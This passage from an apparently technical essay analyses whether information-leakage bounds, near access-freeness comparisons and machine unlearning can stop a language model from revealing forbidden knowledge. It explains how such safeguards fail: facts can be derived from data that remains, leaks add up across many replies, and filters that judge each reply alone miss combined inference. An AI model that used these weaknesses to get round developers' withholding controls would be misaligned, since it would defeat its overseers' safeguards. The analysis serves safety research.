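Saeidian and colleagues argue that developers can still limit what users infer, provided they protect only some features of the data. They distinguish features by their min-entropy under the true distribution, which is the distribution of the process that produced the data. A patient's PIN has high min-entropy, because even someone who knows this distribution can't predict it. The average height in a large sample has a min-entropy close to zero, because that person could predict it almost exactly. Saeidian and colleagues protect case-specific features like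 the PIN, which they call *local*, and allow answers to reveal general features like the average, which they call *global*.

The main theorem uses pointwise maximal leakage. If no answer leaks more than ε bits under the true distribution, then no answer can make any user certain of a feature whose min-entropy is above ε. For a user who knows the true distribution, becoming certain of a feature with min-entropy H would raise the probability of its value by a factor of at least 2^H, which exceeds the limit of 2^ε when H is above ε. Other users can't become certain either, unless they had already ruled out some possibilities, because an answer makes a value certain only if the answer is impossible for every other value, and that depends on the channel, not on the user's prior.

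A limit of 3 bits therefore prevents an answer from fully disclosing a random PIN, which has 13.3 bits of min-entropy. A limit of 13 bits would also prevent full disclosure, but it would let a user's probability for the right PIN rise from 0.01% to 82%. A useful limit has to be well below the secret's min-entropy.

Under this approach, a system can sometimes answer general questions without noise. Suppose each of 200 people in a database is a woman with probability one half, independently of the others, and someone asks whether more than 60 are women. The answer is almost always yes, and a "yes" leaks about a hundred-millionth of a bit. A truthful "no" would leak about 27 bits and break any strict limit, but it would occur in fewer than one in 100 million databases.

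Saeidian and colleagues also conclude that publishing average heights does not violate Terry Gross's privacy. Anyone who knew the true distribution of heights could have used the remark about Lithuanian women to work out her height without the database.

For the same reason, the theorem does not protect established science. Almost any large collection of texts on metallurgy would give the same melting point for a well-known alloy, so this feature has a min-entropy close to zero under the true distribution. Yet a user who considers 1,000 temperatures equally likely gains about 10 bits from the model's answer. Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge that an uninformed user can learn more than ε about a general feature, but they do not find this alarming because the user still cannot become certain of anything specific to one case. However, a developer who wants to withhold the melting point is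 trying to prevent this 10-bit gain.

The developer could count those bits using the user's prior instead of the true distribution, but users have different priors, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a useful limit that covers all of them.

### A model trained without the subject

A better comparison for a forbidden fact is a model that never saw any text about the subject. The developer would remove every document on the subject, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models' answers. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) make this comparison for copyrighted works when they define near access-freeness in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. If their bound is applied to a subject, the real model, p, can give any reply at most 2^c times as often as s, the model trained without the subject.

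This bound would prove that the removed documents add little to what a user can get from one reply, but not that the user gets little overall. If s already gives the forbidden answer 30% of the time, a c of 3 sets no limit. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. A model trained without the text would print it, so the bound allows the real model to print it too. They consider this reasonable, since the user supplied the text.

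The bound also protects short facts less well than long texts. A model has almost no chance of writing a page of a novel it has never seen, so the probability stays tiny even if c is large. But if a fact has ten plausible values, a model that guesses is right 10% of the time, and a c of 3.33 is enough to let that probability reach 100%. A forbidden yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit. Vyas and colleagues note that a few bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but can seriously violate someone's privacy.

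The bound weakens with every reply. If c is 0.1 per reply, the factor is 2 for 10 replies, 1,024 for 100 and about 10³⁰ for 1,000. Under differential privacy, the effects of many replies partly cancel because the ratio of probabilities is limited in both directions. The bound on p limits the ratio in only one direction, so the effects need not cancel. Suppose s picks one of 1,000 replies at random, and p picks one of only 933 of them. Each reply that p gives is then about 1.07 (2^0.1) times as likely under p as under s, and over 100 replies these factors always multiply to about 1,000.

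A developer who had trained s could simply release it. The comparison is therefore most useful when training s would cost too much, but then the developer has no s to compare with. Unlearning methods try to change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) notes that retraining a large language model from scratch is often computationally infeasible. One alternative is to divide the data among several models and retrain only those that used the unwanted documents. This could work for one person's records, but a widely discussed subject would probably appear in every model's share. Other methods remove the data's influence only approximately, and without s the developer cannot directly check how closely the result matches it.

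Even s may give the forbidden answer. Suppose a developer removes every text that states the molecular mass of caffeine. Other texts still show that the molecule has 8 carbon, 10 hydrogen, 4 nitrogen and 2 oxygen atoms, and that these atoms have masses of about 12.011, 1.008, 14.007 and 15.999 units each. The total for all 24 atoms is about 194.19. The model can do this calculation itself, or a user can do it after asking for the formula and the four atomic masses. Also removing the atomic masses from the training data would make the model much less useful for the rest of chemistry.

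*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* describes knowledge as "compositional, interdependent, and dual-use." Other patients' records usually don't determine one patient's diagnosis, but a removed scientific fact can often be derived from the rest of the field. A model that reasons better can derive more from the same texts, so even if removing documents keeps a fact from one model, its successor may still derive it.

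### What carries over from privacy

Some principles of privacy research still apply to forbidden knowledge. Early attempts to protect personal data removed names and other direct identifiers, but combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* compares these attempts to filters that judge each of a language model's replies separately. A developer should limit what a user can infer from all the replies together. Adding up the leaks from individual replies is not enough, because the sum omits the dependence term.

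A limit should also account for what the user already knows. In the earlier example with twenty coins, someone who knows nineteen results can learn whether the number of heads is even from an answer that reveals the last one, but a test that assumes the user knows none of the results would find no leak in that answer. For forbidden knowledge, a developer could assume that the user has textbooks, published papers and other companies' models. Differential privacy goes further and allows for a user who knows everything except one record. A developer cannot assume that much here, because a user who knew the rest of a science might already be able to derive the forbidden fact.

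A leakage figure also means little unless the developer states what is being compared. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a comparison between training with and without one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A similar claim about a forbidden subject would have to specify which documents the comparison model was trained without, how many answers the limit covers and what the user already knows.

The developer also has to specify how to measure the leak. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a program that picks one record at random and publishes it. With 1,000 independent records of 20 bits each, the mutual information between the output and any one record is 0.02 bits, yet every run discloses one person's record in full.
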